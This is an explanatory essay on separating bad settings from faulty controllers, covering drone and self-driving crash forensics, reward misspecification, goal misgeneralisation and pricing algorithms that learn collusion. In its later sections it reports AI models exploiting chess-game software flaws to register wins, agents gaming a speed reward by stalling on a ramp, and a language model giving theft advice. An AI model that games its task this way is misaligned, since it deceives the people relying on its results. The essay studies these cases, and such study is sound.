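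In mid-2026, LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* proposed addressing the secrecy with a public registry on the blockchain that would hold the settings used by Aave's automatic systems and record every change. The registry would start with a different type of asset and could later cover slope2 and the price cap. LlamaRisk also said it had seen cases in which Chaos Labs deployed settings that differed from its own published method, but the summary of that complaint does not identify the cases.

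With such a registry, anyone could have looked up the floor in force at 13:00 on 6 February. If it was 6.5% or lower, LlamaRisk's claim that the program went below its floor would have been shown to be false. If it was 8%, Chaos Labs could not have described the fall as an ordinary calibration of that floor. The registry would not have settled the March dispute, because the ratio, the date and the 3% limit were already public. To settle it, investigators would have needed the agent's code and a specification of what it should do at the limit.

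## How can an investigator tell the two apart?

An investigator has to find out what a faultless controller would have done with the same settings, and whether other permitted settings would have prevented the harm, to tell a parameter failure from a controller failure. A log and a specification may be enough to work out what a faultless controller would have done, but checking other settings usually requires a simulator, whose results are easy to misread.

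### Checking the log against the rule

In a *conformance check*, the investigator applies the specified rule to the recorded measurements and compares the result with what the controller did. *Data Comets* (2020), which introduces a program for viewing drone logs, gives an example. A user complained that a drone had landed as soon as it lost its radio signal, instead of finishing its mission. The log showed that the drone had no mission, only manual commands sent by radio. The autopilot is supposed to land in that situation, so it had worked as specified.

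The check has to use the measurements the controller received, which may differ from the true values. The table shows this check for the heater with the lagging thermometer, where the controller's rule is to correct the temperature by 1.5 times the error.

| Cycle | True error | Error the thermometer reported | Correction the heater made | Rule applied to the true error | Rule applied to the reported error |
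|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| 2 | −5 | 10 | −15 | 7.5 | −15 |
| 3 | −20 | −5 | 7.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 4 | −12.5 | −20 | 30 | 18.75 | 30 |

An investigator who used the true errors would find three wrong corrections in four cycles, but every correction matches the rule when checked against the reported errors. The heater therefore met its specification, unless the specification also covers the thermometer and requires up-to-date readings.

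The investigator also needs the settings in force at the time. On drones with a Pixhawk flight computer, the memory card holds sensor readings, control inputs and a backup copy of the settings, according to *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023). Aave's February dispute stayed unresolved because nobody outside Chaos Labs had equivalent records. Logs can have large gaps. In *RVPLAYER*, Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022) report that a real drone flight with two detailed logging options switched on lost 85.6% of its log entries because the processor was too slow to save them all.

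### MAYDAY: from the crash back to the code

A drone's autopilot contains a chain of controllers. The position controller sets a target speed, the speed controller sets a target acceleration, and so on down to the motors. During a crash they all miss their targets, so the log shows errors for every controller.

*From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents MAYDAY, a tool that looks for the first controller to go wrong. It works backwards through the log from the crash to find when each controller began to miss its target and never recovered, then selects the earliest case. It next works out whether the problem came from a sensor, a setting, a mission command or the controller's own calculation. It then traces the problem through a record of which parts of the program ran, and gives the investigator a short piece of code to read.

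The team tested MAYDAY on ten simulated accidents caused by real bugs in ArduPilot. In each one, it narrowed the search to between 22 and 137 lines of code that included the bug. For comparison, a later version of ArduPilot had about 268,000 lines.

In one of these accidents, an operator slowed a drone from 2 metres per second to 15 centimetres per second to film a site, and the drone then ignored every command to speed up. The program was meant to reject any commanded speed below 20 centimetres per second, but a programmer had written the wrong variable name, so it checked the drone's current speed setting instead. It accepted the command to slow down because the current setting was still 2 metres per second, then rejected all later commands because the setting was now below the limit. This was a controller failure, since the code did not follow its intended rule.

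Another accident is harder to classify. An operator raised a gain to help a drone carry a package. The drone flew straight without trouble, then lost control after a 90-degree turn, more than 9,000 control cycles after the change. MAYDAY traced the crash to code that accepted any gain without checking its range, and Kim and colleagues call the missing check the bug. But ArduPilot's developers replied that adding every such check might make the program too large for the memory of some small flight computers. If they left the check out deliberately, the program worked as designed, and the crash was a parameter failure caused by the operator's choice of gain.

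MAYDAY can't make this distinction, because it assumes that the control design is sound and always traces a crash to the code. It is still a standard reference, and *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of faults in computer-controlled machines, describes it as a structured approach to analysing drone crashes.

### Solving the decision again

If the controller chooses by minimising a cost, the investigator can take a recorded decision, solve it again with as much computing time as necessary, and measure the *optimality gap*:

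gap = J(plan the controller chose) − lowest J of any permitted plan

The investigator must calculate both costs with the weights, limits, model and measurements that the controller had at the time. In the invented crash with posts listed at 1, driving on costs 50 and stopping costs 8, so the gap is 42 and the solver did not find the best plan. With posts listed at 0.1, driving on costs 5, the lowest cost available, so the gap is zero and the car acted according to its settings.

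When a planner is complicated, the investigator may not be able to find the lowest possible cost exactly, but can often put limits on the gap between it and the cost of the chosen plan. Suppose the chosen plan cost 100. If a slower solver finds a permitted plan that costs 60, the gap is at least 40. If the investigator can instead prove that no permitted plan costs less than 97, the gap is at most 3.

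A small gap between two plans can still matter. If the table lists posts at 0.161, driving on has a total penalty of 8.05 and stopping has a total penalty of 8. A solver that accepts any plan within 0.1 of the best could choose either, even though driving on hits the post. Whether this counts as a controller failure depends on the tolerance in the specification. The size of the gap has no meaning by itself, because multiplying every weight by ten makes the gap ten times larger without changing any decision.

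A zero gap doesn't prove that the solver worked, either. In the version of the crash where posts are listed at 0.1 and the solver also times out, the first path on its list happens to minimise the objective, so the gap is still zero. The investigator would need the solver's log to discover the timeout.

### Replaying a crash with one thing changed

In a *counterfactual replay*, the investigator reruns the event in a simulator with one thing changed and checks whether the harm still occurs. Playing back the recorded sensor data is not enough, because if a car brakes earlier in the replay, its camera images should differ from then on, but the recording still contains the images from when it braked late. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash could therefore show when the new software would have started to brake, but after that the recorded data no longer matched the car's position.

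RVPlayer, a tool by Choi and colleagues for replaying drone flights, separates the effect of the surroundings from the effect of the motors. A mathematical model predicts the acceleration the motors should produce, and the tool attributes any difference from the measured acceleration to a disturbance such as wind. For example, if a drone accelerates eastwards at 3 metres per second squared and the model predicts 1, the disturbance accounts for the other 2. In a replay with a different gain, the simulator calculates new motor forces but applies the same disturbance of 2. To save storage, the tool records in detail only when the model predicts badly.

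In the paper's main example, an attacker raises a delivery drone's speed gain from 0.6 to 5.7. For several days, the drone makes only gentle turns and nothing goes wrong. Then it makes a sharp turn in a strong gust and crashes. In the replay, undoing the gain change prevents the crash, and so does removing the gust, but undoing an unrelated change does not. The gain change and the gust were therefore both necessary for the crash. MAYDAY identifies the wrong controller as the cause in this case because it classes all the controllers as abnormal within 0.1 seconds of the turn in the gust.

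When several changes might have contributed, RVPlayer searches for the smallest set whose removal prevents the crash. The drone must also fly as it originally did until shortly before the crash, because otherwise leaving it on the ground would count as preventing the crash. If a replay with the logged data doesn't reproduce the crash, Choi and colleagues conclude that some of the sensor data were false. They then compare the sensors with one another, starting from the known crash site.

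The replays are fairly accurate. The average position error was below 0.73 metres in every test, and the results closely matched real flights in which the team left out the same setting changes. An error of that size is unlikely to hide a violent loss of control, but it could change whether a simulated drone hits a thin cable.

### ROCAS: replaying crashes of self-driving cars

A self-driving car's crash is harder to replay than a drone's because the car reacts to other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) present a method that looks for both the object that triggered a crash and the software setting that let it happen. They tested it on two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and a research system called LAV.

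A neural network in LAV estimates from camera images the probability that the car should brake, for instance for a red light. If the estimate exceeds a threshold of 0.1, the car brakes hard. In one accident, a red truck in a roundabout looked enough like a red light to raise the estimate to about 0.2, and the car stopped where another driver could have hit it from behind.

ROCAS first reproduces the accident in a simulator, using the recorded positions of the car and everything around it. Then, without changing the car's settings, it looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident. It can move, turn, slow down or remove objects, and change the lights or the weather. It favours objects that are close to the car and in front of it. When it removed the red truck, the car drove through the roundabout normally.

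This gives the method a safe run to compare with the accident. The car's modules, such as perception, prediction, planning and control, send each other messages. ROCAS scores the difference between the two runs' messages from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Some difference is normal, so ROCAS looks for sudden increases in the score. It then works backwards from the control module, through the modules that feed it, to the one whose messages changed first. In the red truck example, this was the perception module.

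ROCAS changes settings only after it has identified the module, and it changes only that module's settings. It looks for the smallest change that prevents the accident without altering how the car drove beforehand. Raising LAV's speed limit made no difference, but raising the brake threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 let the car through.

Apollo has 1,114 settings, and searching only one of its four main modules cuts that number by about 86% on average. Even then, changing the settings took 76.3% of the running time, while changing the surroundings took 16.4% and comparing messages took 7.3%. When Feng and colleagues skipped the message comparison and searched the settings of every module, they found no answer within 12 hours.

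They tested the method on 144 simulated accidents in 12 categories, all from earlier research that had already confirmed the causes. Carmakers generally keep data on real accidents private. The paper reports results by category instead of an overall accuracy rate. ROCAS found a responsible setting in 10 categories, which contain 137 of the 144 accidents. Five of those categories show how varied the settings were:

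| Accident | Setting | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo treats a slow car as stationary and hits it | Speed below which an object counts as stationary | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Apollo hits a car that is turning left into its lane | Distance to keep when giving way | 5 | 2 |
| Apollo hits a truck that is skidding on a wet road | Extra width in the check for overlapping paths | 0.1 | 1.0 |
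| LAV stops for a red truck | Brake threshold | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| LAV stops for a traffic light that faces another road | Brake threshold | 0.10 | 0.90 |

For the red truck, the table gives the smaller change of 0.20 from Feng and colleagues' results, not the 0.5 in their worked example.

In the other two categories, no setting helped. Some cars were stationary when other vehicles hit them from the side or behind, and Apollo had no feature for avoiding that. Other cars had no possible route to their destination and wandered into kerbs or plants. These would be design failures if the cars were otherwise working as specified.

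### Suppressing a crash and causing it

A failure is a parameter failure only if a faultless controller with the same parameters would also have caused the harm. ROCAS calls LAV's brake threshold a misconfiguration because raising it prevents the stop, but that doesn't show that a faultless controller would have stopped at the original threshold. LAV's neural network mistook a truck for a red light, so the type of failure depends on what the specification required of the network. If it required the network to tell trucks from red lights, the stop was a controller failure that a higher threshold would have hidden. If it accepted whatever the trained network estimated, the controller behaved as specified and the stop was a parameter failure.

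Even then, 0.5 could be a worse choice than 0.1. Let p be the estimated probability of a red light, R the harm from running one and S the harm from a needless stop. Braking is the better choice if:

p × R > (1 − p) × S, which means p > S / (R + S)

If the estimates are accurate, a threshold of 0.1 is right when running a red light is nine times as harmful as a needless stop. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two are equally harmful, and 0.9 only if a needless stop is nine times as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the car would also drive through a real red light if fog lowered the estimate to 0.4. The estimate for the truck was too high, which is a reason to improve the network rather than change the threshold, because a new threshold would change the car's response to every light.

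Feng and colleagues checked their new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and the cars completed more of their missions than before. This shows that the settings work in similar situations, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform at ordinary junctions, where a high threshold would do the most damage.

The skidding truck shows the same problem in a program that people wrote. Apollo calculated the space the truck occupied by assuming that it faced the way it was moving. Because the truck was skidding, part of it was in Apollo's path but outside the calculated space. ROCAS prevented the crash by widening the margin. Feng and colleagues then read the code and found that using the truck's real angle also prevented the crash. They warned that the wider margin might make the car stop needlessly elsewhere. As with the security camera and its delay, two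 repairs worked, so neither proves what was at fault.

The crash with the left-turning car is a better example of a bad setting. Apollo was set to stop a certain distance short of the other car. With that distance set to 5, the stopping point was too close for Apollo to brake in time, so the planner discarded the stop and kept driving. Apollo also crashed with the distance set to 10, but it stopped with the distance set to 2. The code explains why the setting mattered. The design also contributed, because a planner that can't stop at the set distance could still try to stop closer to the other car.

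*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct test of the parts of a controller. A simulator contains the true position and speed of every object, so it can generate the output a perfect component would have produced. The investigator replaces each component's output with the perfect one, one component at a time. If perfect perception prevents the crash and perfect planning does not, the fault probably lies in perception. In the red truck case, a perfect network would give a probability near zero, and the car would drive on with its threshold still at 0.1.

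In tests with real bugs and deliberately added faults, the method identified the right component every time and the right message in over 98% of cases, usually within 20 minutes. Wan and colleagues use the Tempe crash to explain why it is needed. The log showed that Uber's car had predicted Herzberg's path wrongly, but not whether the fault was in the prediction software or in the classifications it received. However, most specifications don't require perfection. No real camera can see through a parked lorry, so a crash that perfect perception would have prevented is not necessarily a perception failure.

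### Was the collision avoidable?

Simulators can produce thousands of collisions, some of which no car could have avoided. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) call a collision avoidable if the same car with different planner settings would have avoided it in the same situation. The settings are weights that determine how heavily the planner penalises things such as harsh acceleration and danger. This test is almost the same as the second half of the definition of a parameter failure, and no expert has to decide what the car should have done.

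They compared two ways of searching. The first finds a collision and then looks for weights that avoid it. The second looks for the collision and the weights at the same time, and it found more avoidable collisions. The first method tends to find collisions so severe that no weights can avoid them.

Weights that prevent one collision often fail to prevent others. A summary of this research from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (2020) calls this overfitting and describes a later method that searches for one set of weights that prevents several collisions while changing the original weights as little as possible. Finding such a set is stronger evidence that the original weights were a poor choice.

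Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, object that the definition assumes the rest of the car works. If a collision came from faulty logic that no weight can correct, the definition would wrongly count it as unavoidable. They replace the alternative weights with a model of a careful human driver, based on a Japanese industry standard. After noticing a hazard, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge it and 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches full braking of 7.6 metres per second squared in another 0.6 seconds. By these figures, the driver needs about 10 metres to stop from 20 km/h and 24 metres from 40 km/h.

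Tran and colleagues simulated oncoming cars that made U-turns or swerved across the road, in situations where the careful driver would only just have avoided a collision. They tested the open-source driving system Autoware, a version of it with an added emergency brake, and six systems that learn to drive from examples. The systems collided in 176 of 426 runs, although in every situation at least one of them avoided a collision.

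The two standards are more useful together:

| Would other weights have avoided it? | Would the careful driver have avoided it? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A parameter failure, if the controller followed its specification |
| No | Yes | A design failure or a controller failure |
| Yes | No | The settings mattered, but the car would have had to do better than a careful driver |
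| No | No | The collision may have been unavoidable |

The bottom row could also be a design failure, because the careful driver model only brakes, and steering might have worked. The model still helps to separate bad designs from bad luck. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues) avoids this limitation by searching for all the safe paths a car could still take from different moments. An investigator could use such a search to find the last moment when the car could have avoided the crash, and then examine the decisions before it.

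The U-turn tests also show why one replay is not enough. Tran and colleagues ran every situation three times, and in one situation Autoware avoided the collision twice and crashed once. If half of all replays end in a crash whatever the settings, there is a one in eight chance of three safe replays in a row after a change that has no effect. Ten in a row would happen only about once in a thousand attempts.

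### Working out the objective from behaviour

Sometimes an investigator has records of what a controller did but not its objective. *Inverse optimisation* works backwards, looking for weights that would make the recorded actions the best ones available. If the controller chose plan u, the weights must satisfy this condition for every other permitted plan v:

w₁C₁(u) + … + wₙCₙ(u) ≤ w₁C₁(v) + … + wₙCₙ(v)

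Each alternative plan rules out some combinations of weights, but usually many remain. In the earlier car example, lost speed has a weight of 1 and the gap has an unknown weight, w. If the car brakes, w must be at least 0.4, the value at which the car's choice changes, but w could be 0.5 or 500. If the same car later holds its speed when that would leave the gap 4 metres short, and braking would keep the gap on target but lose 5 metres per second, then 4w is at most 5, so w is at most 1.25. Together, the two decisions put w between 0.4 and 1.25, and the investigator would need more decisions to narrow the range further.

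Some uncertainty remains however many decisions the investigator examines. Doubling every weight or adding the same penalty to every plan changes no decision. Setting every weight to zero fits any behaviour, so the investigator has to rule it out in advance. Eisen's study of the two booksellers had a similar limit, because their prices showed which multipliers they used but not why.

The method also assumes that the controller was working correctly. The security camera's best gain is √(q/r), so every positive gain is optimal for some pair of weights. If a programming mistake gives the camera a gain of 3, inverse optimisation gives a q/r of 9, with no sign of a fault. The investigator can detect the mistake only by knowing that the engineers had set q/r to 100, which calls for a gain of 10. Without knowing the settings, the investigator can't use inverse optimisation to tell a faulty controller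 from a working one with unusual weights.

### A decision procedure

1. Find the specification and the settings in force at the time, and decide which sensors and other equipment count as part of the controller.
2. Check the recorded measurements against independent evidence, such as the crash site.
3. Apply the specified rule to the measurements the controller received, or solve its optimisation again, and compare the result with what it did.
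4. If they differ, replay the event with the specified behaviour. If the harm disappears, it was a controller failure.
5. If they match, or if the harm remains, replay the specified behaviour with other permitted settings. If one of them prevents the harm, it was a parameter failure. If a thorough search finds none, it was probably a design failure.
6. Try the successful setting in a wide range of ordinary situations before recommending it.

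The investigator should repeat each replay often enough to rule out chance.

The procedure can't settle a case if the specification is missing or doesn't cover what happened. It also gives an incomplete answer when bad settings and a broken solver would each have caused the crash on their own, because the investigator will still see the harm in step 4 and so attribute it only to the settings in step 5.

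A design failure is especially hard to prove, because the investigator has to show that no permitted setting would have worked. Apollo's planning module has 222 settings. If each had only two possible values, there would be about 7 × 10⁶⁶ combinations, far too many to test. Some crashes also destroy the evidence. Georgia Tech's *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes* describes FIRA, a 2026 tool for crashes in which the drone's computer may not survive, but it is designed to find only one cause, a sabotaged learned model.

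Replay is least reliable when the harm depended on how other people reacted. An investigator could rerun Waddell & Reed's selling program with a lower target, but would also have to simulate everyone who traded with it.

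## Does the distinction hold for controllers that learn?

The distinction still holds for controllers that learn, but it is harder to apply because nobody writes their decision rules. People choose a reward, or score, and training settings, such as how long to train and which situations to practise in. Trial-and-error training then produces a decision rule, usually a neural network, that earns a high reward. If the trained controller causes harm, the reward may have favoured the wrong behaviour, or the controller may have learned something other than what the reward favoured.

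*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the ideal objective (what the designers want), the design objective (the reward they write) and the revealed objective (the one that best describes what the trained controller does). If the reward doesn't match what the designers want, the problem is *reward misspecification*. Any resulting harm is a parameter failure, provided the designers could have chosen a better reward. If the reward is right but the controller competently pursues something else, the problem is *goal misgeneralisation*, which is one kind of controller failure. A controller that gets stuck or acts at random has also failed, but it isn't pursuing a wrong goal.

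Under this mapping, the specification is the reward rather than the trained network, just as at Knight Capital it was the intended design rather than the installed code.

### A car that would not merge

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately trained controllers on wrong rewards. In one simulation, a controller drives a car joining a highway from a ramp. The designers want short journeys but reward a high average speed across all the traffic, which sounds like much the same thing. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but it left the stopped car's passengers stuck and made the average journey longer.

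For example, suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and a merging car would slow everyone to 28. If the car merges, the average speed is 28. If it stops, the average is (20 × 30 + 0) ÷ 21, or about 28.6, so stopping earns the higher reward. Over a kilometre, though, the average journey is about 36 seconds if the car merges, and about 60 seconds if it stops and takes ten minutes. With fewer than 14 cars already on the highway, merging would earn the higher reward, so a test in light traffic would not reveal the problem.

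The large networks did what they were rewarded for, so any harm they caused was a parameter failure if the team could have rewarded short journeys instead. The small networks were worse at earning the reward and did less harm.

### A coin that was always on the right

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved it to random places, the program generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but going right had earned the same points in training as pursuing the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

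A later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why a success rate can be misleading. The trained program got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. A character running to the right often hits the coin by accident, and the trained program may have scored slightly higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A program that faultlessly pursued the reward would have fetched the coin, so this was a controller failure. But people had also chosen the training levels, and when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of them, the program became much better at pursuing it.

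Shah and colleagues give an example in which the relevant choice is a single number, the length of the training games. Their program earns points for collecting apples and loses points when monsters catch it, and it can pick up shields for protection. After training in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even once the monsters were gone. It switched to apples at that point if it had been trained with the same reward in games of 100 steps.

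These cases involve two optimising controllers in a chain, as the Aave incidents did. The training process, which has game length as one of its parameters, searches for the network that earns the highest reward in the practice situations. That network is the program that plays the game. The excess shields result from a parameter failure in training and a controller failure in the trained program, so an investigator has to say which failure they are classifying.

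### From weak optimisation to strong

A reward that is safe with a weak optimiser can become harmful with a stronger one. Pan and colleagues tested nine wrong rewards across four simulated tasks, using networks of different sizes.

| Mistake in the reward | Example | Rewards tested | Rewards that lowered the intended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
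| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Measuring speed only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five harmful cases, the intended score dropped suddenly at a certain network size. The harmless cases may also become harmful under other conditions. In an Atari game, one wrong weight did no harm as the networks grew, but it lowered the intended score when the team trained a network for longer.

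Comparing the stated and intended scores in advance would have given little warning, because in most cases they rose and fell together, even when pursuing the stated score did harm. They tended to move in opposite directions only in the merging task with the average-speed reward.

Whether one of the cases counts as harmful depends on whose intention is used to judge it. A controller that gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients was rewarded for reducing health risk, and larger networks did this better by giving more insulin. A doctor might well prefer the larger networks, but Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they define the intended goal as a low total cost to the patient, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. At those prices, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 or so units.

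Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result. In their model, people care about several features of the world, but the objective mentions only some of them. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- People's utility, meaning how good the outcome is for them, increases continuously with every feature. The objective increases continuously with every feature it mentions.
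- Resources are limited. The possible states s satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases with every feature.
- The optimiser eventually pushes the objective as high as it can go, or without limit if it has no maximum.
- For any level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

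Under these assumptions, for any utility level u, however low, optimising the objective will eventually bring people's utility down to u or below if one of the unmentioned features can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness this guarantee fails for some incomplete objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a program that recommends content. People care about the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table adds the assumptions that revenue and engagement both start at 2 and that no feature can fall below 0.

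| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Stated objective | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true total rises until all four features are equal, then falls below where it started. Anyone who stopped testing at the second row would think the objective was excellent. The loss is limited here only because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0.

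The theorem covers missing features, but not wrong weights. If the objective includes all four features but counts revenue and engagement double, even the strongest optimiser settles at 6.3 for each of those two and 3.2 for each of the others. The true total is 19.0, which is below the best possible but still above the starting point. This fits Pan and colleagues' small sample, in which most of the wrong weights were harmless. But some weights, such as the one on collision damage in the CARLA formula that Knox and colleagues examined, are so small that the term is effectively missing.

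Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest preventing the optimiser from changing features that the objective leaves out, or letting people revise the objective before the world has changed too much. In the example, a hard limit that kept diversity and well-being at 5 or above would stop the optimiser at the best total, 20. They acknowledge that features nobody has listed are difficult to protect.

### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

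The booksellers' prices on Amazon rose because of rules that people had written. Economists disagree about whether programs that learn to set prices will keep them high without such rules.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms that used *Q-learning*. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each price will be in each situation. After each period, it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

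new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ is the weight on future profit. The program also explores by trying random prices, less often over time.

Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices. Calvano and colleagues measured the firms' extra profit on a scale from 0% for ordinary competition to 100% for a perfect cartel. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, the average ranged from 70% to 90%. The programs had learned to punish price cuts. If one lowered its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones.

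If pricing programs keep prices high by punishing rivals that undercut them, undercutting is unprofitable, and a faultless profit-maximiser could charge the same high price. The harm to customers then comes from an objective that counts only the firm's profit. If the programs have instead failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable, they have departed from their objective, and the harm is a controller failure. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that economists call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion. It also proves that Q-learning programs can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting.

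Calvano and colleagues tested for this with a version of the optimality gap. They calculated each program's best response to its rival's final strategy and compared it with what the program did. In a typical experiment, both programs were playing their best response in about half of the 1,000 sessions, and on average they gave up only 0.2% of the profit available. When the programs put much less weight on future profit, so that punishment mattered less, the extra profit fell to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that could have come from the limited choice of prices. This is strong evidence that the collusion in the simulation was mostly genuine.

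The study by Calvano and colleagues is weaker evidence about real markets. With settings in the middle of the range, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day or about ten days at one price a second. The researchers acknowledge that they chose slow learners, but add that prices began to rise much earlier.

The critics include den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022). The journal version of their paper, *Artificial Collusion*, concludes that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales that don't matter to a firm. Competitors also have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, and keep using it even though the first alternative rule the critics tried performs better. The critics think this much coordination would probably require an explicit cartel agreement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in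 Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence of widespread Q-learning in real pricing.

Other critics focus on exploration. Abada and Lambin's paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) studies learning programs that operate batteries and argues that apparent collusion can come from imperfect exploration instead of sophisticated strategy. It suggests a regulator could prevent such behaviour by intervening while the programs learn.

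*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found both kinds of collusion in a simulated financial market. When there was little random trading and prices were slow to reflect an asset's value, the trading programs learned to punish each other. Otherwise, they did not learn to punish each other but still made excess profits because of a bias in how they learned.

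The bias works roughly like this. Suppose a bold strategy pays 2 or 18 with equal probability, an average of 10, while a cautious one always pays 8. A program starts with the right estimate of 10 for the bold strategy. If its learning rate is 0.5, one bad result lowers the estimate to 6, and the program switches to the cautious strategy. The estimate then stays too low unless the program happens to try the bold strategy again. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program would need three bad results in a row, starting from an estimate of 10, before it switched. Good luck doesn't cause a lasting overestimate, because the program keeps using the bold strategy and later results correct the estimate. If all the programs become cautious, they compete less and each makes more money.

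In the noisy markets, Dou and colleagues found that faster forgetting increased the excess profits, while the exploration rate mattered little. This bias is therefore a failure of the trained controller caused by a training setting that people chose.

The firms may have no reason to change such a setting. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) models firms that choose their own exploration rates. High rates would remove the collusion, but the firms choose rates that only weaken it, because they profit from high prices. A regulator could call this a parameter failure even though the firms would consider their settings successful.

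### Can anyone tell in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that every trained controller falls short of its reward, and that every reward falls short of what its designers want. They divide the controller's shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error occurs because the network can't represent the ideal rule exactly. Estimation error occurs because the training data are only a sample of the situations the controller will meet, and optimisation error occurs because the search stops before it finds the best rule. If the reference behaviour were perfect pursuit of the reward, every learned controller would depart from it, so a useful specification has to state how much error is acceptable.

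Maier and colleagues' main claim concerns *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They argue that nobody can know in advance whether gaps between the measure and the real goal will stay harmless or become disastrous under strong optimisation, because that depends on rare, extreme errors. Suppose the stated score is about 1 point too high for most of 1,000 possible controllers, but 100 points too high for one. A search that tries ten controllers will probably miss that one, while a search through all 1,000 will probably choose it. Predicting this requires knowing how common such errors are, which people can't calculate for a goal they can't write down. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI.

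Recent work gives this some support. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI models, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which training on a reward learned from people's preferences produces fewer acceptable answers, even though the reward looked accurate in training.

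The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found also suggest that the breaking point is hard to predict. They tried to detect harmful controllers by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted controller. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

But Maier and colleagues also call harm from continued optimisation a plausible default, and the evidence for this is weaker. Four of the nine wrong rewards in Pan and colleagues' study did no harm at any network size tested, and the mathematical results behind the argument cover only certain probability distributions. The argument is also less convincing for a narrow controller whose designers can measure what they want, as the designers of a merging controller can measure journey times.

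Telling misspecification from misgeneralisation is a separate problem. Maier and colleagues treat limited training data as a second source of misspecification, since the CoinRun training levels gave the same points for collecting the coin and for going right. Calculating the stated reward in the situation where the harm occurred can still distinguish the two faults. The car that stops on the ramp earns a high reward, so its reward was wrong. The program that runs past the coin earns nothing, so it learned the wrong goal. Testers can make this check before release, but only if they think to try levels where the coin has been moved.

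The test doesn't work if nobody can say what the reward would have been. InstructGPT's developers used human ratings to train the language model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but Shah and colleagues describe how it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training had included few harmful questions, this could be goal misgeneralisation. But the developers had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred such answers, which would make it misspecification. One of the developers guessed that the raters had disagreed, and Shah and colleagues left the case unclassified.

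## How should a simple optimiser be evaluated?

A simple optimiser needs tests of its settings, of the controller and of the closed loop, because a test that reveals bad settings can miss a faulty controller, and vice versa. In the invented crash, a tester who checked only that the planner chose its lowest-scoring path would approve the version with the low score for posts, and one who checked only the table would approve the version with the slow solver. Testing is easier than for a trained network because people wrote the objective and the decision rule, so testers can calculate what the controller should do and compare it with what it does.

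### Testing the settings

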